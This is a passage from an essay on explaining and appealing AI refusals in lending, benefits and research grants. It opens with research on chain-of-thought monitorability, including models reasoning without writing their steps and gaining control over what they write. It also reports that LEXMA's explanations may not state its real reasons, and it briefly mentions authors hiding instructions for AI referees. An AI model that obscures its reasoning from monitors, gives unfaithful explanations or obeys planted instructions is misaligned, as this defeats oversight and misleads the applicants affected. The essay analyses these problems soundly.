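The damage is not inevitable. OpenAI also graded written reasoning by accident, investigated, and concluded that this probably had little effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's eventual output, whatever that output was. The reasoning became more revealing in all three models they had deliberately made harder to read, and it also improved in models they had not altered. Their method probably avoided the damage because it rewarded reasoning for its link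 to the answer rather than for looking acceptable.

That link may weaken anyway as models become more capable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited ability to shape their written reasoning on request as reassuring. But in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and co-authors report that models that are better at predicting ordinary text after their initial training are also better at solving problems without writing anything down. Some later stages of training can also increase a model's control over what it does write. Wang and co-authors call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026)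 collects further evidence for the first trend.

This matters more for funding decisions than for difficult mathematics. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain most of what led to the answer. A loan file is much easier, and a strong model can probably reach a verdict on one without written steps, so whatever it writes beforehand may have little effect on the verdict.

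### LEXMA's mortgage letters

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) tried to make the explanation part of the decision. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on American mortgage records from 2024. For each application, the resulting system, LEXMA, writes private reasoning, then a short explanation for a loan officer or the applicant, and finally "approved" or "denied".

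The researchers trained LEXMA in three stages. It first imitated decisions and explanations written by GPT-5. When GPT-5's decision differed from the real lender's, the researchers asked it to identify its likely mistake and try again, so some of the explanations LEXMA imitated were written to fit the lender's decision after GPT-5 had first reached a different one. LEXMA then practised on 15,000 applications, and the researchers rewarded it whenever its decision matched the lender's. In the last stage, they rewarded it for writing applicants polite letters readable at an American eighth-grade level.

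LEXMA's version for loan officers agreed with the lender on 84.5 per cent of applications, compared with 63.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 87.5 per cent for a good model built from decision trees. Lenders approved about three-quarters of the applications, so approving everyone would have scored about 75 per cent. Three experienced loan professionals preferred LEXMA's explanations to those of the untrained Qwen model in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public did so in 418 of 536.

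These preferences do not show that the explanations are faithful. Readers saw only a summary of the application and two messages, so they could judge whether a message was clear and sensible, but not whether its reasons had produced the decision. The untrained model also made many more wrong decisions, so readers may have preferred LEXMA's messages partly because they agreed with the outcome. The final stage of training directly rewarded politeness and readability, which would make a message more pleasant whether or not it was true.

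The researchers argue that LEXMA's explanations are closely tied to its decisions, because the explanation comes first and the reward for a correct decision reinforces both. The design is reasonable, but the model still has access to the full application when it decides, and a correct decision earns the same reward whether the preceding explanation gave the real reasons or only plausible ones.

The error rates that Cheng and colleagues report imply that the version for applicants approved about 74 per cent of applications before the training in tone and about 87 per cent afterwards. The version for loan officers also approved about 74 per cent, so the applicant's letter and the officer's note would give different decisions for at least one application in eight. Cheng and colleagues describe the decisions as essentially unaffected, probably because the overall accuracy barely changed. Perhaps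 a friendlier letter makes the word "approved" more likely to follow it. That would at least show that the explanation influences the decision, but a lender is unlikely to want the letter's tone to determine who gets a mortgage.

The changed-fact test would be easy to run on LEXMA. The researchers removed each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex from the records, but the example application they print still gives the minority share of the neighbourhood's population. Somebody could alter that figure, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and see whether the decisions change and whether the explanations mention it.

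### Applying written criteria one at a time

A defender of language models could reply that the funder should write down its criteria and have the model assess each one in a separate request, instead of asking for an overall verdict. The model would quote the passage it relied on for each assessment, and ordinary software would add up the results. The reasons would then be a record of the steps that led to the rejection rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

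Suppose the muscle-disease funder requires 10 points out of 15, and the model gives the team's proposal 4 for importance, 2 for methods and 3 for feasibility. The proposal fails with a total of 9. Anyone can check the sum and see that one more point for methods would have been enough. The team can also read the quoted passage and point out that the model overlooked the paragraph after it. This is much better than a page of free-form criticism that may have had nothing to do with the ranking.

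The record cannot show why the methods got 2 points. If the funder replaces the name of the team's little-known university with that of a famous one and the score rises to 4, the letter reported the low mark accurately but left out the reason for it. The mortgage models also had a fixed list of nine standard reasons, yet they chose from it differently depending on the neighbourhood, so a fixed list is not enough to ensure that the stated reasons are true. Those models picked their reasons after deciding, however, so separate assessments might not fail in the same way.

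Scoring each criterion separately makes improper influences easier to find. An influence shows up in a yes-or-no decision only when it changes the outcome, but it can move a methods score by a point even in proposals that would have passed or failed anyway. The funder could run the changed-fact test on each criterion with a few hundred old proposals, then drop or rewrite the criteria whose scores respond to facts that shouldn't affect them. Any influence that remains matters less for a criterion such as savings, because the applicant can disprove a misreading with a bank statement, whatever caused it.

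## Would an applicant who acted on the explanation be accepted?

Even when a refusal letter gives the real reason, an applicant can fix that problem and still be refused the next time. There may have been a second reason, fixing the first problem may have weakened another part of the application, or the cut-off may have risen. These risks differ between benefits, loans and grants, and with grants no explanation can remove them.

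### Counterfactuals and recourse

Suppose a bank tells a woman that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. The example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their definition of a counterfactual explanation, everything except the stated features stays the same. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, so they look for the one that changes the application least. They measure the size of a change like this:

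> distance = sum over all features of |new value − old value| ÷ typical spread of that feature

Dividing by the spread puts pounds of income and years of employment on a common scale. The explanation can help the woman understand the decision, contest it if the bank has her income wrong, or get a different decision next time.

This definition doesn't require the change to be possible. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted law students' grades. The model would have predicted an average grade for one Black student if the student had scored 33.5 on the entrance test and been white. That is useless as advice, but it does prove that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show whether the prediction depended on it, because it describes only some of the facts that mattered.

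Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes that the applicant can make, which is what recourse requires. They solve this problem:

> minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = accept and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the application, a is a set of changes to it, f is the model, and A(x) contains all the changes this applicant could make. The solution is the easiest of these changes that reverses the decision. For example, A(x) excludes any change of age, and it allows someone to gain a doctorate but not to lose one.

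For example, the three-feature scorecard gave 4 points for each $1,000 of income and 10 for each year of credit history, and subtracted 3 for each per cent of the card limit in use. The refused applicant had 300 points. If the pass mark is 420, she could make up the difference by earning $30,000 more, by waiting 12 years, or by cutting her card use from 60 to 20 per cent. The last is probably easiest. But suppose the pass mark is 550, and she wants to reapply within a year and could raise her income by at most $10,000 in that time. Clearing the card would take her to 480, the raise to 520 and the extra year of history to 530, so she would have no recourse.

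For models that add up weighted features, Ustun and colleagues can either find the easiest change that would get an applicant accepted or prove that there is none. A lender can therefore check, before it uses a model, whether some applicants would have no way to be accepted. The researchers tried this on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Some versions of a model gave everyone a way to be accepted, while others with nearly the same accuracy did not. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that a default stops counting against a borrower after a time.

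The method still depends on someone deciding sensibly which changes are feasible. In another test, the changes listed for a 28-year-old applicant included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late.

### Several grounds for one refusal

In Arunkumar V's public housing case, if the family acted on a correct letter about its assets, it would be refused again because it owns a home. US federal regulations (eCFR) list assets and home ownership as separate reasons for refusal.

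Arunkumar V turns this into a general test. Call a set of facts a ground if those facts are enough to force the refusal by themselves and no smaller part of the set would be. A ground can contain more than one fact. Under the food assistance rules, one consists of being enrolled at least half-time in higher education and meeting no exemption for students, and changing either fact removes it. The test is then:

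> An explanation gives recourse if and only if the changeable facts it cites include at least one fact from every ground.

If the explanation cites no fact from one of the grounds for refusal, that ground remains however the applicant changes the cited facts, and it is enough to refuse her. If the explanation cites at least one fact from every ground, the facts it leaves out contain no complete ground. They therefore cannot force a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must get her accepted. The changes cannot include what she is applying for, since telling a student to apply for a different grant would not help her get this one.

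So when two grounds for refusal have no fact in common, an applicant who acts on a letter that gives only one of them will still be refused, however accurate the letter is. The study covered seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). In six of them, acting on any one correct reason would not have been enough in 95 to 100 per cent of the refusals that had two or more grounds. The exception was a set of rules for shared computer code, where the grounds had a fact in common.

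Arunkumar V then had 20 language models write 141,750 explanations of refusals in 420 test cases. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program containing the rules checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 95 per cent of them.

For applications refused on several grounds, acting on the explanation would have led to acceptance in 92 to 99 per cent of cases with the five frontier models, and in 23 to 70 per cent with the 11 smallest. Performance fell as the number of grounds increased.

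| Number of grounds | Small models | Small models asked to name every rule | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

An agency that checked only whether its letters were correct would miss these failures. When a refusal had one ground, checking whether a small model's explanation gave a true reason was a good way to tell whether an applicant who acted on it would be accepted. This check scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When a refusal had several grounds, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models. Language models acting as judges also missed the failures when asked whether the reasons were correct, and gave high marks to between 84 and 89 per cent of the explanations. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the judge GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97,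 but the weakest of the three judges scored only 0.67, so an agency would need to test its judge first.

The 92 to 99 per cent is also an upper limit on how often the advice would work. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would succeed, even if the explanation recommends a different change. The researcher therefore took the explanations that 13 of the models, including two of the frontier models, had addressed to the applicant and tested the exact changes they proposed. Those changes worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

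The best remedy is to have the software that made the decision list every ground for rejection, and to use the language model only for the wording. When three of the smaller models had the full list, applicants who acted on their explanations would have been accepted in 95 per cent of cases on average. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate in public housing cases fell from 100 per cent when it could read the rules to 15 per cent when it saw only the application and the decision.

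Arunkumar V found that, under the benefit rules, no realistic change would reverse 45 per cent of the food assistance refusals with several grounds, 70 per cent of those for student aid and 86 per cent of those for public housing. The obstacle was a fact such as citizenship, or a conviction that bars a family permanently. These percentages count each possible combination of facts once, so they do not show how many real claimants are in this position. But some certainly are, and the most useful thing an agency can tell them is that no change would help, so that they look for money elsewhere. The study did not measure whether the models' explanations included this.

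### Side effects, costs and time

With a points score, a large improvement in one feature can make up for weakness in another, which a list of minimum requirements doesn't allow. But *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes several other difficulties that arise with loans.

An applicant who follows the explanation might still be refused because changing one feature can change others. If a lender tells a man to earn more and he moves to a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment goes back to zero. If the model uses both, he may be refused again. If he had stayed and waited for a raise, a smaller increase might have been enough, because his time in the job would also have grown. The lender can reduce this risk by also listing the features he should keep the same.

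Benefits can have the same problem. If the family in the housing case sold its home, the proceeds might push its assets back over the limit. A letter that named both grounds would count as a success in the recourse study, because the study's program lets each fact change without affecting the other.

The same change is also harder for some people than for others. If the scorecard applicant's card limit is $5,000, cutting her use from 60 to 20 per cent means paying off $2,000. That is easy for someone with savings and close to impossible for someone whose rent takes most of her pay. Neither formula accounts for this unless somebody supplies the information. The distance formula uses only how much each feature varies among the people in the lender's data, so it may treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another. To find out what is easiest for a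 particular applicant, a bank would have to ask about her health, family and plans, which most people would rather not discuss with a lender. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, which seems better because the applicant can then choose.

Advice about the easiest change can also hide the main reason for a refusal. If a bank tells a borrower with two recent defaults on his record only to earn a little more, he will not know to check whether the defaults are really his. A lender that wants to help therefore has to give the main reasons and the advice separately.

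Lenders also retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following advice may be judged by a different model when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues propose that a lender keep the old model for her, or promise by contract to approve her if she makes the stated changes within a fixed period. This would make the explanation much more valuable to her. But the lender would bear the risk that she has become less creditworthy in some other way, or that a recession has begun, so a six-month promise is more realistic than a five-year one.

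Even when a bank keeps its promise to accept applicants who meet its conditions, other applicants can end up worse off. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), a theoretical analysis, finds that a lender able to offer conditional acceptance may start imposing conditions on applicants it would previously have accepted outright. Applicants just below the old cut-off gain a chance of a loan, but those just above it have to do extra work for one they would have received anyway.

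### A hundred proposals for ten awards

Unlike a benefits agency or a bank, a research funder with a fixed budget cannot accept more applicants just because more of them deserve funding.

Suppose a funder scores 100 proposals on a 100-point scale and funds the best ten, the lowest of which scored 80. It accurately tells each of the other 90 teams what would have raised its score to 81. If one team follows the advice and nothing else changes, it wins next year and displaces another team. But if all 90 follow it and ten new proposals replace the funded ones, 100 proposals again compete for ten awards. However good the advice was, at most 10 of the 90 teams, or 11 per cent, can succeed.

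In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) gives the number of places divided by the number of people rejected as the general upper limit on the share of rejected applicants who can get in. He also ran experiments on income and credit records in which only a fixed share of applicants could succeed. When every rejected applicant close enough to reach the old cut-off was advised, they put in effort, but hardly any more of them got in than if nobody had done anything.

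Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated a competition much like the invented one. It started with 100 applicants and ran for 50 rounds, each with ten places and between 8 and 12 newcomers. They measured what share of the applicants who reached the previous cut-off were then accepted. In the version where those who acted on the advice followed it exactly, this share fell close to zero once about half of the applicants acted on it and at least nine newcomers arrived each round. Real applicants are less obedient, but the arithmetic behind the result does not depend on that.

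A funder could respond by advising fewer people. In one of Jabbari's tests on invented data, choosing whom to advise cut applicants' wasted effort by more than half, while the share accepted fell only from 14.4 to 13.9 per cent. But this means withholding useful advice from some refused applicants. When the same method was applied to income records, 84 per cent of the eligible men received advice, compared with 67 per cent of the eligible women. A public funder would have trouble defending either result.

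Referring rejected applicants to other funders has the same limit if those funders have no money left either. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies applicants who can choose among several decision-makers, and finds that the advice that is best for each applicant individually may stop working when capacity is limited.

None of this makes feedback on grants pointless. If the 90 teams really improve their projects, the funder ends up supporting better research, even though just as many teams lose. (Changes that only raise the score are a different matter.) A team can also use a good criticism in the study itself, whoever pays for it. The mistake is to present the criticism as a route to acceptance. Fonseca and colleagues suggest giving applicants a percentage chance of success instead of an implied promise, and a funder with a few years of records could write something like this:

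> Your proposal met our standard and ranked 24th of 100, but we could fund only ten. Reviewers doubted that 40 patients would be enough to show an effect. Over the last three years, we funded 15 per cent of the revised proposals that had originally ranked between 11th and 30th.

The team can correct the reviewers if it had planned for 400 patients, and it can decide whether a 15 per cent chance is worth another month of writing. That figure would probably overstate a typical rejected team's chance, because more promising teams are more likely to resubmit. It would also fall if many more teams resubmitted. For the muscle-disease team in 140th place, an accurate percentage might be low enough that the team would spend the month on something else.

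## Do explanations help applicants game the system?

When rejected research teams act on a funder's feedback, the funder benefits only if their projects improve, not just their scores. Gaming means changing the information a system scores without changing what its owner wants to measure. Many organisations, especially lenders, keep their scoring rules secret to prevent it. Unlike the trade-secret argument, this argument for secrecy would apply even to a council or research charity with no competitors.

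### Gaming and improvement

The refused scorecard applicant owed $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, or 60 per cent. If the bank tells her that this was the main reason, she could spend a year paying off $2,000, which would probably make her a safer borrower. She could also pay off the $2,000 with money borrowed from her brother just before the card company reports her balance, then use the card to pay him back a week later. The bank would see 20 per cent either way, but in the second case she would owe as much as before.

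A research team whose reviewers doubted that 40 patients were enough has a similar choice. It could improve the study by bringing in a second hospital and recruiting 80, or it could keep the same 40 and have a language model write a more authoritative paragraph about them. The new paragraph would game the review unless it contained a sound statistical argument that the reviewers had missed, in which case the team would be correcting a mistake.

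Whether a change counts as gaming depends on what the feature is for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects children by the number of books in their home, which predicts success at school. Parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) points out that an exam, by contrast, can lead students to learn the subject. The examiner then has no reason to object that they changed their behaviour to get a better mark.

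When a benefit's conditions are published, explaining refusals gives applicants very little extra help in gaming the system. The retired tenant can read the £16,000 savings limit on a website before she applies. She could get below it by having her daughter look after £1,500, but the Housing Benefit rules count money that claimants have given away in order to qualify. The council relies on that rule and on checking her bank statements, and would gain nothing by hiding the limit.

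### When faking pays

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a two-step game. The funder publishes its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change their features. An applicant whose real features are x presents whichever features y give the highest value of:

> f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it rejects it, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected changes their features if the lowest-cost way to pass costs less than 2. The funder wants to accept the people who deserved it on their real features, so every change counts as gaming in this model.

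Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to each applicant, each point of score costs 5 to fake, and the cut-off is 600. Faking 20 points costs 100, so if applicants who would only break even go ahead, everyone with a real score of 580 or more will reach the cut-off. The funder notices and raises the cut-off to 620.

| Real score | Cost of reaching 600 | Result with a cut-off of 600 | Cost of reaching 620 | Result with a cut-off of 620 |
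|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | 150 | Refused | 250 | Refused |
| 590 | 50 | Accepted after faking | 150 | Refused |
| 605 | 0 | Accepted | 75 | Accepted after faking |
| 625 | 0 | Accepted | 0 | Accepted |

With the higher cut-off, the funder again accepts exactly the people whose real score is at least 600. But applicants between 600 and 619, who already deserved to pass, must now pay to do so. If there is one applicant at each of those 20 scores, together they spend 1,050 on changes that help nobody. Milli and co-authors studied this side effect, which *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes as the social burden of optimising for accuracy.

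The burden is worse for applicants who don't know the rule or won't fake anything. To defend itself against other people's gaming, the funder wrongly rejects someone who applies honestly with a real score of 605. An explanation would help her more than it would help the fakers, because they already know what to do.

The higher cut-off restores accuracy only because everyone in the example can fake equally well. Björkegren and his co-authors note that if everyone had the same ability to manipulate, all the scores would shift together and the predictions would be as good as before. But suppose a paid adviser lowers one applicant's cost to 2 a point. He can now add 50 points, and passes with a real score of 570. Another applicant, whose cost is 10 a point, can add only 10 and fails with a real score of 605. No cut-off will separate them correctly, because any cut-off high enough to reject him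 will reject her too.

Differences in applicants' ability to game the system can occasionally help the bank. If the people who can find $2,000 at short notice are also the most likely to repay a loan, the bank learns something true about them from a temporarily low card balance. But this would be a harsh way to select borrowers, since it rewards having a relative who can lend you $2,000.

A funder that can estimate what faking costs could use the estimate to design its rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for many kinds of cost, including cases like the books, where each state has its own price. They also showed that, for costs in general, even finding a rule close to the best one is computationally intractable.

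### Drawing effort into improvement

A good rule would make real improvement the sensible choice for applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) studied when a rule can do this. Suppose a research team has 40 hours to spare before it reapplies. Spending them on a pilot study would raise its mark for methods by 2 points, while rewriting the application would raise it by 4. The team will rewrite, however much weight the funder gives to methods. But if the funder adds a separate mark for pilot data in a public archive, which rewriting cannot earn, and gives that mark enough weight, the pilot study will become worthwhile.

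A funder's criteria can encourage real improvement over gaming only if no easier activity produces results at least as good on every feature the funder can see. If one does, changing the weights on those features won't help, and the funder has to observe something new. A team told that its methods were unconvincing may simply rewrite the proposal, whereas a team told that it had no pilot data has a reason to run a pilot study. The more specific explanation is harder to game, provided that the funder checks the data.

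Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) treat the choice of which counterfactual explanations to release as part of the system's design, because applicants will act on what they learn. The bank could truthfully tell the scorecard applicant that she can lower her card use to 20 per cent by reducing her debt to $1,000 or by getting her limit raised to $15,000. Only the first change would reduce what she owes, so the bank has a good reason to recommend it. But the bank should not imply that this is the only way to pass, and the advice does not replace the principal reasons for the rejection.

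### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, Colombia began interviewing households to give each family a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over time. National household surveys, which did not affect eligibility for benefits, showed no such jump.

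Much of the cheating seems to have happened in municipal offices. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on one day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which would fit with politicians exchanging benefits for votes. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been poor enough to deserve the help, in which case the formula was also at fault.

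The timing does not quite prove that releasing the formula caused the cheating, because the public was also learning that an interview alone did not bring benefits. But it would be hard to produce a jump at exactly 47 without knowing how answers were scored.

This is good evidence for guarding a formula from officials who enter the data and want to be re-elected, but much weaker evidence against explaining refusals to applicants. The officials had the whole formula and could change thousands of records. A family told that its water supply had raised its score would still have had to get an interviewer to accept a false answer.

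Colombia responded by introducing a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003 and by limiting interviews before elections. Camacho and Conover cite research finding that individuals manipulated the new system too, so secrecy did not end the problem.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that estimate their creditworthiness from how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested what happens when people learn the rule behind such an estimate. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they built an app that paid rewards. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and recorded how they normally used their phones. In later weeks they paid people to change one habit at a time, such as the number of calls they made, to find out how hard each was to fake.

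The researchers modelled the cost of faking as growing with the square of the change:

> cost = ½ × difficulty × (new behaviour − normal behaviour)²

They estimated that sending ten texts more or fewer than usual in a week costs a typical person about 2 cents, and making ten more or fewer calls about 24 cents. They then trained standard rules, which predicted a characteristic such as income from people's normal behaviour, and robust rules, which also accounted for how people would respond to the rule. The robust rule for income put nearly three-quarters less weight on texts sent than the standard rule did, but only 13 per cent less on calls made.

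In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a characteristic such as a high income. The researchers told some participants only this, and also told others the rule the app used to guess. The table shows the typical error across all the characteristics, which is the gap in dollars between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if its guesses had been correct.

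| Type of rule | Participants did not know the rule | Participants knew the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rules 23 per cent less accurate. The robust rules, when disclosed, were 9.3 per cent less accurate than the hidden standard rules, so using them avoided more than half of the loss of accuracy. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance.

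These figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary refusal letter. Participants who knew the rule saw exactly how much each behaviour would change their payment, and they had a calculator with sliders. One example in the study's online appendix (2026) pays 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls. An American adverse action notice lists up to four factors without saying how much each one counted. Most of the behaviour in the experiment was also far easier to change than a record of missed payments. But real loans could attract organised fraud, which a weekly reward of a few dollars would not.

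The experiment also suggests that secrecy protected the rule partly by making people waste their effort. When participants did not know the rule, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, whereas 75 per cent went in the right direction when they knew it. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, so this interpretation relies on the overall pattern.

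### Proposals written with language models

Phone records have a limited number of features, but an applicant can rewrite a research proposal in endless ways, and language models have made rewriting nearly effortless. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how the use of language models relates to funding success. Their data cover 2021 to 2025 and include about 5,700 confidential proposals that two American universities submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic research. They also include about 131,000 published awards from the two agencies.

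To detect AI writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and compared the wording of the two versions. They then estimated what share of the sentences in each later abstract a language model had altered. Use of language models rose sharply from 2023. Many abstracts showed almost no sign of it, while in a second group the estimates clustered around 10 to 15 per cent of sentences.

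At NIH, proposals with high AI use (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use (the 25th percentile). This compares proposals by the same researcher, so the difference does not just reflect better scientists using more AI. At NSF there was no significant link. At both agencies, proposals with more AI writing were closer in content to what the agency had recently funded. NIH projects whose proposals had more AI writing also produced about 5 per cent more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

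The study cannot show that AI writing caused the NIH advantage. Researchers may use language models more for safe projects, which NIH might have preferred anyway. The similarity to earlier awards does seem to go beyond style, because rewriting the old abstracts with a language model hardly changed how distinctive they were.

If AI does help people win grants, some of that help is legitimate. A clearer proposal lets reviewers see a project's strengths, and researchers writing in a second language have the most to gain. The help becomes gaming when the text makes an ordinary project look better than it is. Either way, applicants can learn what a funder likes without rejection letters, by reading its published awards or having a language model read them.

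In response, NIH will not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, while NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use but does not require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Neither rule is easy to enforce, because a detector that estimates AI use from word choice is much more reliable across thousands of abstracts than for a single author.

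The PNAS study concerns success under the agencies' ordinary review, so it does not show how an AI reviewer would react to AI-written text. Laurito and co-authors reported in 2025 that language models choosing between descriptions of the same kinds of products, papers and films tended to prefer those written by language models. Grant proposals are longer and more technical, and newer models may behave differently. A funder could test its own AI reviewer by having a language model rewrite a few hundred old proposals without changing the science, then checking whether the new versions score higher. If they do, the reviewer has a fault, and telling applicants less won't fix it.

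Authors can also hide instructions to an AI reader in a document. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* analyses this form of manipulation in academic peer review.

### Who learns a secret rule

Secrecy makes gaming harder, as the Kenyan results show, and it may be enough for a rule that a funder uses once. But Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. The Kenyan study recounts a press report of a fraudster who spent several months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards. He worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

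Applicants can also guess a lot from the questions on a form. Björkegren and his co-authors cite a study in Indonesia in which a question about flat-screen televisions was added to a census. This led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, even though nobody had told them how the answer would count.

Hidden rules are learned mostly by people who see many decisions. A university research office may handle hundreds of proposals a year and keep the reviews. A credit adviser sees which clients get loans after which changes, and thousands of websites offer to help people "hack" a credit score. Someone applying for her first loan, or a team at a small hospital writing its first proposal, has no such experience to draw on. Secrecy therefore favors repeat applicants and people who can pay for advice, and it hides the rule best from those with the least experience of gaming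 it. Refusal letters that explain the decision would narrow the gap between these groups.

Organisations often combine secrecy with retraining, hoping to stay ahead of gaming. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, this sometimes produced a cycle. Once people fake a feature, it stops predicting anything, so the retrained model gives it little weight. People then stop faking it, it becomes informative again, and the next model relies on it again.

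American lenders have had to give reasons for rejections since 1976, and credit scoring still works, which is somewhat reassuring. Nobody knows how much better the scores would predict if lenders had kept their reasons secret. Scoring probably still works partly because much of the information in a credit file comes from other lenders, so borrowers cannot simply write in better answers.

### Reasons that are safe to give

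The risk of giving a reason depends on how cheaply an applicant could fake the fact in question, and whether the funder would notice.

| Reason given | Easiest way to fake an improvement | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| £17,000 in savings | Conceal an account | Low if the council checks with banks |
| Two recent defaults | Get a false correction into the credit file | Low, because other lenders supply the record |
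| Only two years of credit history | None, since time has to pass | Very low |
| 60 per cent of card limit used | Move the debt elsewhere for a few days | Moderate, but lower if the bank averages several months |
| No pilot data | Invent some | Low if the funder inspects the data |
| None of the listed keywords | Add the words | High, but tolerable if experts read whatever passes |
| Too many text messages | Send fewer | High |

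Most reasons that would help an applicant correct a mistake are low-risk to disclose. If the council has the tenant's savings wrong, she needs to know the figure it used, and telling her does not make her bank statement easier to forge. The riskiest disclosures are exact weights and cut-offs for features that are easy to change, and tools that let anyone test unlimited variations. A funder can limit these without refusing to give reasons. It could tell a borrower that card use counted heavily against her but not that three more points would have been enough.

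Fraud detection is the best case for withholding some information. If the Department for Work and Pensions told claimants exactly which pattern had triggered a check, organised fraudsters could avoid that pattern. But the department can keep the pattern secret and still tell a claimant why it refused her, for example because it could not confirm her address. The pattern only determines which claims staff examine, and a refusal should rest on what they find.

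A lender that scores people on their text messages has a harder choice, because telling a refused borrower the real reason will lead others to send fewer texts and make the score less accurate. But if the lender hides the reason, she cannot object to it, and anyone with 30 SIM cards can still discover it. The lender would do better to give texts less weight, as the robust rules in Kenya did, or to stop using them.

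## Which appeal procedures correct wrong rejections?

A good refusal letter may show the retired tenant that the council missed her Pension Credit, but she still needs someone with the power to change the decision. An appeal is any procedure for getting a refusal reviewed and changed, from a quick correction to a hearing before a judge. The procedures differ in what applicants must know to use them, and all but one help only people who challenge their refusals.

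### What each procedure needs

The cheapest procedure is to correct the data and run the system again. If the council enters the Pension Credit, its software will apply the same rule and award the benefit. A bank can do the same when a credit file lists somebody else's default. In a 2012 study for Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports. About one in five of them got a correction after disputing an error, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper loan. Applicants need to know which facts the system used before they can correct them. Running the system again with the right facts doesn't correct a bad rule or model.

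In an internal reconsideration, staff of the same organisation review the decision. They can accept new evidence or notice that a colleague misread the form, but they usually apply the same policy. The applicant has to know which condition she failed and why, so that she can give the staff a specific reason to change the decision.

A fresh review is done by someone who does not know the AI's verdict. A reviewer who receives only rejected applications can infer the verdict, so the muscle-disease funder could give a specialist ten proposals, some that the model rejected and some that it passed, without saying which were which. If she ranked the team's proposal above several that had passed, the funder would have good reason to reconsider it. She would need the proposals and the criteria, but not the model's reasons. At "la Caixa", by contrast, the reviewers knew which proposals the models had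 flagged, and they confirmed the rejection of one that later won a grant.

An independent tribunal can overrule the organisation and may also rule its policy unlawful. The tribunal needs the most information: the facts, the rule, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. A hearing also lets a claimant answer questions, which is partly why the Supreme Court required one in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The GDPR right to contest an automated decision is weaker because the organisation itself may hear the challenge.

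| Procedure | What the applicant must be told | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and rerun | The facts the system used | A bad rule or model |
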